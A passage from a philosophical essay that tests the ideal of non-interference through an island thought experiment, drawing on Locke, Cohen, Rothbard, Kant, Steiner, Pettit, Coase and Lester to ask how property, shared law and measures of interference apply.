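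Cohen objected in *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985) that it is arbitrary to compare Ben only with how he would be if the orchard stayed open. Ben might have managed the orchard as well as Ada, and now he has to take orders from her. In the second part of *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality* (1986), Cohen considered people who own nothing and whose labour nobody wants to buy. Under Nozick's test, they have no complaint even if they die, because they would have died without private property too.

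In *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, Spafford (2023) prefers to compare Ben with how he would be if Ada had never existed. He argues that the baseline of an entirely unowned world lets people excuse a harmful act by counting it together with other people's helpful ones. For example, a nurse might leave a small metal ball in a patient's chest during an operation that saves the patient's life. The patient is better off than if nobody had operated, but that hardly justifies leaving the ball there. Similarly, a farmer might appropriate a field that a neighbour used to enjoy and grow peanuts, to which the neighbour is allergic. The neighbour gains a great deal from other people's farms, but it is hard to see why those gains should excuse this farmer.

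A defender of the weaker condition could say that the surgeon can easily operate without the ball, whereas a system of property may not work if people must check, before taking anything, whether that act on its own leaves somebody worse off. That seems right for a large society. But on an island with one orchard and two people, there is no larger system to appeal to, so Ada's fence has to be justified by its effect on Ben.

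### Asking everyone first

Ada could avoid the dispute by asking Ben. If he agrees to the fence, the baseline no longer matters. But on this approach she would have to ask everyone who could have used the orchard.

Sir Robert Filmer, a seventeenth-century defender of absolute monarchy, used this requirement against writers who thought people had first held the world in common. If everyone had a right to use everything, he argued, nobody could have turned any of it into private property without the consent of everyone alive. If even one person had refused, the change would have unjustly robbed him of his right. Filmer thought it absurd to suppose that all mankind had ever agreed, so he concluded that the world had never been common in that way. He believed God had given it to Adam.

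Locke replied that if people had needed such consent, they would have starved in the middle of plenty. A man who picks up acorns under an oak and eats them has obviously done nothing wrong, though he asked nobody.

This is a good argument for eating acorns but a much weaker one for owning an oak forest and leaving it to one's children. *A Minimalist Theory of Appropriation* (2022) argues that if people have a natural right to appropriate things, it derives from a more basic right to preserve themselves and is therefore strictly limited. Ada can't use even this limited right to justify her own meals, because she doesn't count her survival as a good. She can see, though, that requiring everyone's consent would starve Ben. She can easily consent to everything he does, but he would also need the consent of everyone else, and he has no way of reaching some of them.

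Philosophers still argue over a version of Filmer's point. The objection is that if people are moral equals, nobody can impose new duties on others just by taking something. Bas van der Vossen replied that taking a thing only changes the facts to which existing duties apply, and so creates no new ones. Spafford (2020), in *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?*, argues that he is mistaken. Van der Vossen's idea seems to fit occupying better than appropriating. Ben already has a duty not to tread on people, so when Ada lies down somewhere new, she changes where he may step without giving him a new duty. But if she tells him to keep off a rock she left an hour ago, it is much harder to find an existing duty that he would breach by sitting on it.

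Cohen worked out what would happen if everyone needed everyone else's consent. He imagined two people, Able and Infirm, who each own themselves and jointly own everything else. Able can produce what they need to live, while Infirm can produce nothing. Neither may use the land unless the other agrees. Able can't wait for Infirm to die and then take over, because Cohen supposed that Able would die at least as soon without production. If they bargain in their own interests, Able gets no extra share for his talent, since it is worthless to him without Infirm's permission.

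In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, Cohen (1986) looked for a way to combine self-ownership with equality. He considered joint ownership of the external world but decided that it left self-ownership empty, because people can do virtually nothing without using parts of that world. If Able needs permission to stand on the ground, he doesn't control his own life in any way that matters, even though he owns his arms and legs.

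According to Spitz, in *Left-Wing Libertarianism*, Nozick also worried that egalitarian limits on appropriation would make everyone's use of the world depend on unanimous approval, and so leave people with self-ownership in name only. Cohen replied that a worker who owns nothing, and can't use any land or tools without an employer's permission, is in much the same position as Able. Nozick thought such a worker might still have all his rights. If the worker's rights are intact, the self-ownership Nozick defended gives people very little control over their lives, and he could not easily object to joint ownership for doing the same.

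Able and Infirm are stuck because each has a veto. People can also share a world by leaving it open, so that anyone may use what nobody else is using. Able could then plough a field without Infirm's permission, though he could not stop Infirm from walking across it afterwards. The resource strand does not require Ben to have a veto over everything he might have used. It shows at most that he has lost something, which he may have had only a liberty to use.

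### Rothbard's three options

Rothbard used a similar paralysis to defend self-ownership. Block (2025), in *Contra Matt Zwolinski on Murray Rothbard on Ownership and Property*, restates the argument and calls it one of the most brilliant insights in political economic philosophy. It offers three options:

1. Each person owns himself or herself and nobody else.
2. Everyone owns an equal share of everyone.
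3. Some people own all the others.

Under equal shares, each of eight billion people would own one eight-billionth of every human body. Block says that nobody could lift an arm or open their mouth to eat without permission from a majority of their owners, so everyone would die. The owners may not even be able to give permission, because they would need permission to open their own mouths. Rothbard rejected the rule of some people over others because nobody can point to a difference between the two groups that would justify it, which leaves self-ownership as the remaining option.

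In earlier work, Zwolinski objected that Rothbard had left out most of the possibilities. A person might own herself except that others have a claim to her help in an emergency. She might be free to sell her labour but not her kidneys, or she might owe some tax on what she earns.

Block replies that mixed cases don't abolish basic categories. We can still call people left-handed or right-handed though some are ambidextrous, and blue and yellow are still colours though they combine to make green. He treats a duty to help in emergencies as a form of shared ownership, in which each person owns perhaps 99 per cent of herself and other people own the rest. He adds that such a duty would be ruinous, because somebody in the world is always in dire need and nobody could refuse to help.

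Zwolinski (2026) answers that Rothbard went beyond sorting views into groups. He ruled out two groups to prove the third, which works only if there are no others. By the same method, one could say that everyone is either left-handed or right-handed, that being left-handed is unacceptable, and that everyone must therefore be right-handed. Zwolinski also denies that a duty to help has to be unlimited. Most theories that include such a duty make it depend on things like how much it demands of the helper and how close the emergency is, so a duty to rescue a child drowning nearby does not imply a duty to spend one's life on distant famines.

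Zwolinski's argument is stronger. If Block makes the list complete by stretching shared ownership to include every view on which other people have some claim on a person, he can no longer reject that option by saying it would kill everyone. Block himself grants that it wouldn't if people who own 99 per cent of themselves may eat without asking. The paralysis objection refutes only the version in which others have a say over everything a person does, which hardly anyone holds.

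Even if Rothbard's argument succeeds and Ada fully owns her body, she still can't lift her arm without someone's permission if other people own every place where she could stand. Waldron made this point about the homeless. Anyone who rejects shared ownership of bodies because it would cause paralysis should be equally worried about property rules that leave some people nowhere to go.

### Owning oneself and nothing else

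Spafford keeps self-ownership and gives up private property. He starts from a strict version of Locke's condition, under which a person can appropriate a thing only if respecting her claims to it would leave nobody worse off than if she had never existed.

Hardly anything passes this test. Suppose someone appropriates a fish pond and stops people from emptying it. Most of them gain, because they can buy fish for years instead of eating free fish for a few weeks. But if even one person wanted fish only for those few weeks, the appropriation fails the test. That person has much the same power as Filmer's lone objector, though he can only stop others from owning the pond, not from fishing in it.

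Spafford adds that owners can waive their claims whenever they like, and that this must not leave anyone worse off either. In his example, an explorer claims a waterfall, and then a hiker arrives who wants to swim there every morning. Her sunscreen would make the only drinking water taste of soap for ever, so she is better off if the explorer keeps her out. But the explorer could let her swim once and then never again, leaving her with soapy water and no more swims. Since ownership would give the explorer the power to do this, the waterfall stays unowned. Owners of almost anything could waive their claims selectively in a similar way, so he concludes that practically nobody owns anything outside their own body.

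Bodies pass the test more easily. If Ben needs a kidney and Ada refuses him hers, he is no worse off than if she had never existed, since her kidney would not have existed either. But if she stands in the only doorway to his office and he may not push her aside, he loses wages he would have earned had she never existed. On Spafford's view, she therefore can't acquire a claim against that push. Spafford accepts a weaker form of self-ownership, on which people have a claim against physical contact only if it brings nobody any benefit apart from the effects of the contact itself, or if someone could get its other benefits without it. Ben may not take Ada's kidney, but he may move her if she is lying across the only path to the spring.

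One could conclude the opposite, that if ownership means a right against all unwanted contact, almost nobody passes the test even for their own body. Spafford accepts that this would be consistent, but sees no reason to insist on the stronger right. His weaker right would be too weak by itself. In one of his cases, a man throws glass bottles off a tall building because he loves to watch them smash on the street. He doesn't care whether they hit anyone, so his fun doesn't come from the contact, and under the weaker right the people below have no self-ownership claim against him.

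Spafford deals with such cases by giving people claims about how others use unowned things. These claims depend on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should be equally well off except where someone is worse off because of a choice he is responsible for. If a lumberjack would block a jogger's path by felling a tree, and this would leave her worse off through no fault of her own, she has a claim that he not fell it. The people in the street usually have a similar claim about the bottles.

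So nobody owns the tree or the path, but people can still exclude one another from using them. In another of Spafford's examples, a woman has a claim against a man using a small guest house, because using it would make him better off than she is. Then a forest fire destroys his home. Without the guest house, he would now be worse off than she is, so she can no longer keep him out. Unlike an owner, she can't sell her claim or give it away, and she loses it when their luck changes.

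This arrangement lets people use things without permanently excluding others from them, which is most of what Ada wants. But who may use a thing depends on a comparison of how well people's lives go. Ada has no view about whether Ben should be as well off as she is, so she would have to adopt a second value to apply the arrangement. Spafford also allows people to own things outside their bodies in two exceptions. One is a world without scarcity, where Hume thought nobody would bother to own anything. The other is a place so isolated that nobody else will reach it during the owner's lifetime, which is close to the exception in the argument against Ada.

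She can keep part of the arrangement without the equality. She could avoid fencing anything off, use what is plentiful, take no more from the wood than grows back, and move from the dry spot by the spring when Ben comes for water. If only one dry log is left, she can leave it for him. This works because Ben wants to be warm. If he too valued only mere coexistence, he would leave the log for her, and neither of them would use it.

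## Isolation, separate domains and shared law on a finite earth

Ada can leave the last dry log for Ben, but she would die if she left him everything she might use. Even under the argument against her, she could do as she pleased if nothing she did could affect anyone and nobody else could ever have used what she used.

### The sealed shelter

MacAskill and Mogensen consider a possible exception to their own argument, in which someone seals herself off from the rest of the world in a bomb shelter in Utah. Inside, she could do as much as she liked without disturbing anyone outside. But she would first have to buy the shelter, travel to Utah and stock up on provisions, which would delay other travellers and shoppers and so change who is born. If driving to the shop for milk is wrong under the Paralysis Argument, so are these preparations.

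Ada holds non-interference as a constraint, and people usually think you may not break a constraint once even to avoid breaking it more often later. Someone who thinks murder is wrong, for example, doesn't think she may murder one person today to stop herself from murdering two tomorrow. On that view, Ada can't justify a few weeks of disturbance by the lifetime without any that would follow, though this reasoning would persuade someone who wanted to keep her total interference low.

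The shelter does even less to prevent interference over resources, because nobody else can live on that patch of Utah or eat the tinned food inside, however good the seal is. The exception therefore applies only to people who are already isolated through no action of their own, such as the sole survivor of a shipwreck on an island that no ship will ever pass.

Suppose Ada were that survivor. She would interfere with nobody, but only because nobody else is there. The same would be true of a castaway who would gladly smoke somebody out of his hut. The two castaways differ in what they would do if a boat arrived. So an isolated person can value non-interference, but her days alone aren't examples of leaving others alone.

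A hermit who withdraws to avoid disturbing anyone does act on the value of non-interference. But withdrawing would not let Ada live beside Ben, as she wanted.

Laitinen, in *Broader contexts of non-domination*, finds a related idea in the political philosopher Philip Pettit and in followers of Hegel, who all hold that a person's freedom consists partly in her relations to others. On this view, a castaway isn't fully free even though nobody gets in her way, because being free is partly a standing one has among other people. Even if doing whatever she likes all day is freedom enough for the castaway, Ada can't learn from her life how to treat Ben.

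### Kant's round earth

Kant thought that people could not rely on isolation. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), his main work on law and politics, he wrote that people on an unbounded plane could scatter so widely that they never had anything to do with each other. But the earth is a sphere, so someone who keeps walking away from her neighbour eventually starts getting closer to him again.

As Huber (2016) reconstructs it in *Theorising from the Global Standpoint*, Kant's argument goes roughly like this:

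1. People have bodies, so they must be somewhere in order to act at all.
2. Nobody chooses to be born, so everyone has a right to be where "nature or chance" has put them.
3. While one person occupies a place, nobody else can occupy it.
4. The earth's surface is finite, so people can't get out of each other's way for good.
5. So where each person is, and what she does there, bears on what everyone else can do, and each person possesses her place in common with all the others.

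Much of this also appears in the resource strand of the argument against Ada, where the conclusion is that she interferes with Ben just by taking up room. Kant concludes instead that Ada and Ben each have a right to the room they take up, and that they need to find terms on which to share. If he is correct, Ada does not wrong Ben merely by existing, though she may still have to move off the path to the spring.

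Kant had trouble classifying this right. Huber's doctoral thesis, *Kant and the Global Standpoint* (2017), quotes a draft in which Kant calls it "innate but nevertheless established". It seems innate because nobody can exist without being somewhere. But it is also a claim to something outside the person, and it restricts others as soon as she is born.

The earth's size matters more to Kant's argument than its shape. Two people could easily avoid each other for life on a sphere as big as the sun, but they would meet every day on an endless plane if it had only one spring. The earth is small enough for Kant's purposes. Dividing its land equally among eight billion people would give each person a little under two hectares, including deserts and ice.

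### Possession in common

Huber argues that Kant's "possession in common" differs from the joint ownership that left Able and Infirm stuck, each needing the other's permission. Huber contrasts Kant with Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century Dutch jurist.

Grotius held that God gave the earth to everyone in common to meet their needs. At first, people could use whatever they found, but they couldn't keep others from using it before or afterwards. As they came to want more than caves and animal skins, they gradually turned use into property through agreements, many of them tacit. People in extreme need regain the old right to use things. The contemporary philosopher Mathias Risse has revived this account without relying on God. He argues that a country whose people have more than their share of usable space and resources should admit more immigrants.

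For Grotius and Risse, common ownership is a relation between people and the earth, and they ask how to divide it fairly. Kant wrote in his notes that common possession is a relation "to other humans" who are on the same surface at the same time. He called it disjunctive, a term from logic. If Ben must be at the spring, in the wood or on the beach, then placing him at the spring rules out the other two, and ruling out any two leaves the third. Huber sees a similar connection between people who share the earth. If Ada is on the rock, Ben cannot be there, so where each person is helps determine where everyone else can be.

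None of this settles who gets the rock. Huber admits that Kant's idea offers no ready-made solutions, but thinks it is valuable for how it frames the problem. On this view, people who can't get away from each other have to negotiate, and they can keep questioning the borders and property they inherit. This helps Ada, who might have hoped that she only had to keep her distance from Ben, but she still needs to know which terms to accept.

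### Separate domains

Hillel Steiner's answer, which looks like the one Ada would choose, is to give each person a separate portion of the world to act in. *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (Schmidtz 1996), a review of Steiner's main book, reports that Steiner begins by granting that people unavoidably restrict each other's freedom. For Steiner, justice is about how to arrange those restrictions.

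Steiner even held that the total amount of liberty never changes. As Schmidtz explains it, when someone puts a beer in his refrigerator, he becomes free to fetch it and his neighbour becomes unfree to do so. Schmidtz finds this uncompelling, and it does seem odd to say that a world full of refrigerators offers no more freedom than one without them. But if Steiner is correct, Ada can't reduce the total amount of unfreedom by keeping still, and can only change whose freedom she restricts.

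Steiner's main requirement is that rights be compossible, meaning that people can perform all the duties that go with them. Schmidtz gives the example of a florist who has promised to deliver flowers to a wedding and must also return his rented van at once. He can't do both, so the claims against him are not compossible. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, argues that such conflicts can arise whenever rights refer to purposes, like getting flowers to a wedding. To prevent them, each duty must have its own separate portion of "action-space". He thinks that only rights to particular things can be kept apart in this way, so all genuine rights are ultimately property rights. These rights may be limited to particular times, so that two people can own the same thing in turn.

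On the island, Ada might own the spring until noon and Ben might own it for the rest of the day, and each might own half of the wood. If Ada kept to her share, she could drink, chop and sit down without asking anyone. Taking up space would no longer interfere with Ben, because the space would be hers.

The spring may not need such a strict division. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) objects that two actions can overlap without interfering with each other. If so, Ada and Ben could both have a right to fill a bucket at dawn, as long as the spring could fill both. Separate portions would then be sufficient but not necessary to make rights compossible.

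Rights over smoke are harder to divide. Titles to the air that forbid anything from crossing aren't compossible, since no living person could respect them. But Ben's title could allow smoke in the evenings, or only when Ada has no drier wood, or never. People could perform the duties under any of these titles, so compossibility doesn't determine which one Ben should have.

Schmidtz makes a similar point about courts. Litigants usually can't look up the exact limits of their rights, because a judge has to work those limits out to settle the dispute. Steiner regarded this as a nightmare, since the judge would be making up the rights afterwards. Schmidtz questions whether it is so bad, and thinks that law and personal morality both develop this way, in response to actual conflicts. That seems right, but until Ben complains and someone rules on it, Ada can't know whether her fire stays within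 her portion.

Steiner also has to say who draws the first boundaries. He asks how people should divide a bundle of apples to which all have the same title. If each had a title to the whole bundle, their duties would conflict, so each must have a title to an equal share. According to *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, under such views people may take land and minerals without permission, but they owe compensation to anyone left with less than their share of the value. Steiner would collect these payments in a global fund to which everyone has an equal claim.

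This avoids Filmer's problem of the lone objector, but it relies on a right to equal freedom, which Ada can't derive from non-interference. Drawing the line also limits Ben, since Ada may now keep him out of half the island.

### Equal freedom under a common law

Kant also began from a right to equal freedom, but he didn't think people could divide up the world by themselves. Huber quotes Kant's definition of freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", so far as everyone else can have the same independence under a universal law. Kant thought this was the only right people are born with.

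Property is a problem for this right, because Ben would depend on Ada's will if she alone could decide where he must keep out. Kant's solution was that people may claim things before there is a state, and whoever arrives first may draw a boundary, but these claims are provisional. Only public laws that bind everyone and express a will they all share can make them conclusive. People therefore have a duty to set up or join a state with such laws.

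Ada and Ben might agree that neither will light a fire when the wind blows towards the other's hut, and that they will take turns at the spring if it runs low. Ada would then no longer decide alone how much smoke Ben has to breathe, and Ben couldn't forbid all fires just because he dreads them. This is better than leaving each of them to judge what is minor.

Their law could still be bad. A ban on all fires would apply equally to both of them, and so would permission to burn anything at any hour, although the permission would make only Ben ill. Requiring equal freedom should rule out some laws that merely use the same words for everyone, but it is hard to say how many without deciding which freedoms matter most. If the two disagree, nobody else on the island can settle it.

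Ada may worry that she would interfere with Ben by holding him to a law he never wanted. A follower of Kant can reply that Ben can't stay out of the matter, because if he refuses to discuss the spring and drinks whenever he likes, he is imposing his own terms on her. This reply is good because they both use the spring, but it would be a poor defense of a law about what Ben eats for supper.

Kant held that right must govern relations between states, and between people and foreign states, as well as relations within a state. If any of these parts is missing, he thought, the others must finally collapse, so a law for one island would not be enough. Kant's view at least covers the smoke that drifts to the next island, whose people never agreed to Ada's rules and whom she cannot compensate because she has no boat.

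### Power that nobody uses

Republicans, in the sense that goes back to ancient Rome, deny that non-interference is enough for freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that the Romans considered a person free if he could make a standard range of choices as he wished, under the law's protection, whatever others wanted him to do. A slave was unfree no matter how much freedom of action his master allowed him. Republicans call such uncontrolled power over another person domination.

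Pettit often illustrates this with Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do almost anything she likes, but only because he is fond of her, and he could stop her if he changed his mind.

Suppose the only way to the spring crosses Ada's land, and for thirty years she has let Ben through every morning. She has been a perfect neighbour by her own standard. A republican would say she has dominated him all along, because she could have closed the path any morning and he couldn't have stopped her. To leave him free, she would have to give up that power, perhaps by granting him a right of way she can't take back.

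People can also interfere without dominating. If Ben asks Ada to lock up his tobacco and return it only at a day's notice, she interferes when she refuses him a pipe tonight, but on terms he controls. A law that restricts her fires needn't dominate her either, if she has a real say in it and can challenge it.

The smoke example shows that a republican needs some further reason to care about accidents. If Ada can smoke Ben out whenever she likes and nobody will stop her, she dominates him even on nights when no smoke reaches him. But when a stray gust fills his hut with smoke, nobody is exercising power over him, though he coughs just as much.

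*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* explains that freedom as non-domination requires that people not be exposed to arbitrary power, either in their actual situation or in a range of possible ones. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus and other critics object that constraints people barely feel would then count as sources of unfreedom.

This matters on an island without police. If Ada is stronger than Ben, she could burn down his hut tonight. She would never do it, but on a strict reading she dominates him merely by being able to, even if she lies still on the beach. This resembles the original argument, except that it concerns the effects Ada could have rather than those she does have. But it doesn't require her to stop acting. Instead, she has to help set up a check on herself, such as other islanders who would come to Ben's defence. That is a strange task for someone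 who only wanted to be a quiet neighbour, and she can't complete it with only two people on the island.

Republicans leave it fairly open where boundaries should go. Pettit's *Freedom in the market* (2006) holds that freedom from domination puts important limits on the rules of property and exchange without implying that property is theft. Ada could own the land around the spring, as long as owning it didn't give her control over people who need the water.

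### Newcomers

Suppose the island has twelve acres, Ada and Ben hold six each, and a sailor washes ashore. Schmidtz uses the same numbers. On Steiner's view, each of the three is now entitled to the value of four undeveloped acres, so Ada and Ben each owe the sailor two acres' worth. If they had taken only five each and left two wild, the sailor could have those two, and Ada and Ben would still each owe him one acre's worth.

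Schmidtz objects to Steiner calling such payments redress, because Ada and Ben have done nothing wrong. He imagines a hundred people, each with a lot a hundred feet wide that shrinks by about a foot whenever someone new arrives. He thinks they would come to see every stranger as a threat. Latecomers also benefit from what earlier people have built, including hot running water, which he thinks is worth more than a share of bare land.

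Steiner has a partial answer. He says that people breach a duty if they take or keep more than leaves enough and as good for others, so Ada and Ben would wrong the sailor only if they kept all twelve acres. But then a storm at sea can make a fair holding unfair overnight. Losing some land would matter little to Ada, who has no plans for her six acres, but Ben may have planted beans on his.

A Kantian gives the sailor less land but a firmer right to stay alive. According to *Common Possession of the Earth and Cosmopolitan Right*, a state's right to control its territory and a desperate visitor's right to enter it both rest on the original community of the earth. Refusing a place to someone who needs it to survive would therefore contradict the basis for controlling territory. Ada and Ben can't justify turning the sailor away by saying they were there first, because being there gives them no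 better title than his. This argument doesn't entitle him to a third of the island, and it doesn't cover a visitor who could safely sail on.

A republican should worry if Ada and Ben let him stay but give him no land, no secure access to water and no say in the rules. He would then have to please them every day in order to drink, so they would dominate him even if they were kind to him for the rest of his life.

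### Conventions without agreement

Steiner, Kant and Pettit each rely on a principle of freedom that Ben may not accept. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, doubt that people need to agree on principles to live together. Their paper is about designing AI systems, but it starts from human societies, which they compare to a patchwork quilt, borrowing the image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Conventions, norms and institutions let different groups live together while they go on disagreeing about what matters. Traffic laws, for example, let strangers cross a city safely without caring where anyone else is going.

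People with separate domains still interfere in each other's affairs. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who won't make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups that lobby for rules binding on everyone. They think a society has to manage such conflicts through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, and they prefer many overlapping centres of authority to a single powerful one.

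This partly suits Ada, since she and Ben could follow a custom about fires without sharing any values. But Leibo and colleagues are mainly explaining what makes coexistence stable, and they allow that people may follow a rule because they think it legitimate, benefit from it, are used to it or are forced to follow it. A custom that Ben follows only because he is afraid of Ada could keep the island peaceful for years.

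## Choosing between actions when some interference is unavoidable

Customs, separate domains and shared laws can all reduce how much Ada interferes with Ben, but on the broad definition she still interferes a little whatever she does. That leaves the weaker rule of keeping interference as low as possible, which could mean minimizing either Ada's own interference or the total on the island.

### A limit on one's own conduct or a goal for everyone

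Suppose four islanders plan to row to Ben's beach tonight and each cut one of his nets. They will steer by the lamp that Cal, another islander, always leaves in his window. Cal knows nothing about the plan. Ada can't reach the four, but she can lock Cal out of his hut before dusk, and without the lamp they will stay at home. By locking him out, she would interfere with Cal once to prevent four interferences with Ben.

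If Ada's goal is to minimise interference by anyone, she should lock Cal out. If non-interference is a constraint on her own conduct, she must leave him alone, even though Ben will lose his nets.

One approach is to choose the action that leads to the fewest rights violations overall. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", as quoted on a University at Buffalo course page. He held instead that rights limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) describes his example of a mob that will go on a rampage, violating many people's rights, unless someone violates the rights of one innocent person. Nozick thought that even then the innocent person's rights should not be violated.

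According to lecture notes from Pomona College, a sheriff who accepts this view faces no dilemma. He must not kill one innocent person to save others, and he is allowed but not required to save them in some other way, so his requirements never conflict. He can always comply by not shooting, whereas Ada has no option that complies on the broad definition.

The slides of *Nozick on Rights* ask why people who care about a constraint should not also care how often it is broken. Nozick answered that each person is an end, not a tool for other people's purposes. The 2011 chapter *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* objects that his discussion shifts from "to some extent" to "entirely". It is easier to show that Cal is not entirely at other people's disposal than to show that nobody may ever inconvenience him for an evening to prevent four crimes.

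Ada has a simpler answer. She wants to leave people alone, and locking Cal out would interfere with him. Similarly, someone determined never to lie needn't try to reduce the number of lies in the world. Ada can therefore still focus on her own conduct and give up only the requirement that she never interfere. Of the options open to her now, she chooses the one by which she herself interferes least. Under this rule she leaves Cal alone, and she can still choose when every option interferes with somebody.

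### Lester on the smaller imposition

Lester, in *A response to "Libertarianism and pollution"*, argues that libertarians should give up the demand for zero imposition. If he lights a fire to cook and keep warm, his neighbour has to put up with some smoke, but if the neighbour can force him not to light it, he has to go without heat and cooking. Either outcome imposes on someone, so Lester thinks people should choose the smaller imposition, perhaps with some compensation.

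Lester applies this to driving. Letting people drive imposes a tiny amount of pollution on everyone. He gives this less weight if the person affected also drives, receives goods by road, or chose to move to a place with traffic. A ban would impose huge burdens on almost everybody, so he would allow driving. Lester compares the two impositions and picks the smaller, whereas Sobel asks whether the benefits are some multiple of the harm.

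For Lester, the size of an imposition depends on how much it matters to the victim. In *A Critical Commentary on the Zwolinski 2013 "Libertarianism and Liberty" Essays*, he says that the imposition in a game of Russian roulette is roughly the sum the victim would have to be paid to accept the risk. He also says that locking up a man known to be a serious danger to others imposes on him, but less than he imposes on his potential victims by being at large, so in theory they may detain him in self-defence.

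Lester adds a general rule against violating liberty, even when a violation looks likely to produce more liberty, because he thinks such schemes don't work in the long run. Without this rule, his view might seem to let Ada lock out Cal, who is harmless. Lester's protection of Cal therefore depends on a prediction, whereas Nozick would protect Cal even if the scheme were certain to work. Lester would reply that his principle is a practical one for the real world, not one for every case a philosopher can imagine.

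A harder problem is to say when stopping someone imposes on them. In *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, Zwolinski used the abolition of American slavery to show how hard it is to add up a society's freedom, since abolition freed the slaves but took away some of the slave-owners' freedom. Lester replies that the owners lost only "license", the power to impose on others, and that taking it away did not impose on them. But then Ben could say that putting out Ada's fire takes away only her license to fill his hut with smoke.

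Lester needs to show some difference between the two cases. One possible difference is that Ada could have enjoyed her fire if Ben had never existed, whereas the owners could not have had slave labour without slaves. That seems relevant, but it brings back the dispute about baselines, because it measures Ada's loss against a world without Ben.

### Coase on reciprocal harm

Lester's argument resembles Coase's point that protecting one side from harm means harming the other. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) concluded that people should ask which harm is more serious, not only how to restrain a firm that harms its neighbours.

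One of Coase's examples was *Sturges v Bridgman*. A doctor had lived next door to a confectioner for eight years without trouble, but in his new consulting room the noise of the confectioner's machines stopped him from listening to his patients' chests. Since running the machines would harm the doctor and stopping them would harm the confectioner, Coase saw the case as a choice between more doctoring and more confectionery.

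Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the court's ruling would not affect whether the confectioner's machines ran. Suppose the noise costs the doctor £100 a year, and stopping the machines would cost the confectioner £150. If the doctor has a right to silence, the confectioner can pay him £120 to put up with the noise, which leaves both better off. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor will offer at most £100 for silence, and the confectioner will refuse. The machines run either way, and the ruling affects only whether the confectioner pays the doctor. But Coase stressed that bargaining does have costs. When smoke reaches many people, making a deal with all of them may cost more than it is worth, and then the ruling can determine whether the smoke continues.

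Coase also discusses *Bryant v Lefever*, a dispute over who caused a smoke nuisance. A man's chimneys had worked well for decades until 1876, when his neighbours rebuilt their house with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof. The air could no longer circulate freely, so whenever he lit a fire, smoke came back into his house. A jury awarded him £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed the judgment. Bramwell, who had written "live and let live" in the brickmaker's case, held that the man caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires. Coase thought both sides caused it, since removing either the wall or the fires would have stopped the smoke.

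Coase was right that both were causes, but it doesn't follow that both interfered. A man who gets shot is also a cause of his injury, since he wouldn't have been hit if he had stayed at home, yet nobody would say he interfered with the gunman. If being a cause were enough to count as interfering, Ben would interfere with Ada just by having lungs. Coase didn't need to say who interferes with whom, because he wanted to know which arrangement would maximise the value of production.

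Coase and Lester both discuss what happens when someone restrains another person. A court that forbids Ada's fire imposes on her, but if she chooses not to light it, she gets cold without anyone having imposed on her. So when the choice is hers, their argument gives her no reason to light the fire unless going without one would also interfere with somebody, which it sometimes does.

### Three ways to measure interference

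Suppose Ada has to get through a freezing night. She could light a large fire on the headland, which would burn hot and send its smoke high over the village, where twelve people would notice a faint smell. She could light a small fire outside her hut, which would smoulder, fill Ben's hut with smoke and make him ill. Or she could light no fire and take the last empty bunk in the boathouse, where her snoring would wake four fishermen. Nobody else would have burned the wood or used the bunk, although somebody could have.

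The table counts each log or bunk as one option and measures loss by how many fish the people affected would want as compensation: a quarter of a fish for each villager, twenty for Ben and two for each fisherman.

| What Ada does | People affected | Options removed | Loss as judged by those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fire | 12 | 10 | 3 fish |
| Small fire | 1 | 3 | 20 fish |
| No fire | 4 | 1 | 8 fish |

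The small fire affects the fewest people, going without a fire removes the fewest options, and the large fire causes the smallest loss. Ada can't decide which of the three interferes least until she chooses a measure.

Counting people is the worst of the three measures, because it treats someone who notices a faint smell the same as someone who spends two days in bed. Counting options seems more promising, but the result depends on what counts as one option. Zwolinski asked whether to count particular actions or general kinds of action. If Ada counts kinds, neither fire removes an option, since people can still burn wood. But going without a fire means taking the last bunk in the boathouse, which stops anyone else from sleeping there, so it changes from the best choice to the worst.

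Zwolinski borrowed an example from the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who compared London with communist Albania. Albania had few traffic regulations, but its people lacked basic civil liberties. Someone who merely counted restrictions might conclude that Albanians were freer than Londoners. Lester replies that people can compare amounts of liberty without an exact unit, just as they can see that one object is bigger than another. He suggests looking at which way people migrate. Such comparisons work in extreme cases. Ada doesn't need a unit to know that burning down Ben's hut would be worse than anything in the table. But the table already gives exact figures and the measures still conflict, so more precision wouldn't resolve her difficulty.

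Schmidt (2013) argues in *Freedom and its Distribution* that measuring a person's freedom requires considering both how many options they have and how valuable those options are. Ada has no values with which to rank Ben's options, but she can use his, which favours measuring his loss in fish. Using his judgement doesn't mean she is concerned for his welfare, as long as she uses it only to compare intrusions and wouldn't light a fire just because he enjoyed the smell.

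Still, the number of fish people would accept as compensation is a flawed measure of how serious the interference is. A hungry islander might accept one fish for a cough that a well-fed neighbour wouldn't put up with for ten, so exposing hungry people to smoke would look less serious. Someone like Sobel's tycoon, who is terrified of contamination, could ask for a thousand fish and outweigh everyone else.

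Adding up losses causes further trouble. If the large fire reached a hundred people instead of twelve, the total loss would be 25 fish, making it the worst option even though nobody lost more than a quarter of a fish. Schmidt opposes simply maximising a society's total freedom, partly because it can be unfair to impose great burdens on a few people for the sake of the total. Minimising interference can be unfair in the same way. Suppose Ada can choose each night which of three neighbours gets her smoke, and Ben minds it slightly less than the other two. To keep the total as low as possible, she must send it to Ben every night. Most people would want the neighbours to take turns, but then Ada would be valuing fairness as well as non-interference.

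Ada can make some comparisons without choosing a measure. If she burns dry wood instead of wet, the smoke is thinner, reaches no more people and bothers them less, and she uses no more logs. She can therefore rule out wet wood whenever she has dry.

### Whether total interference can fall

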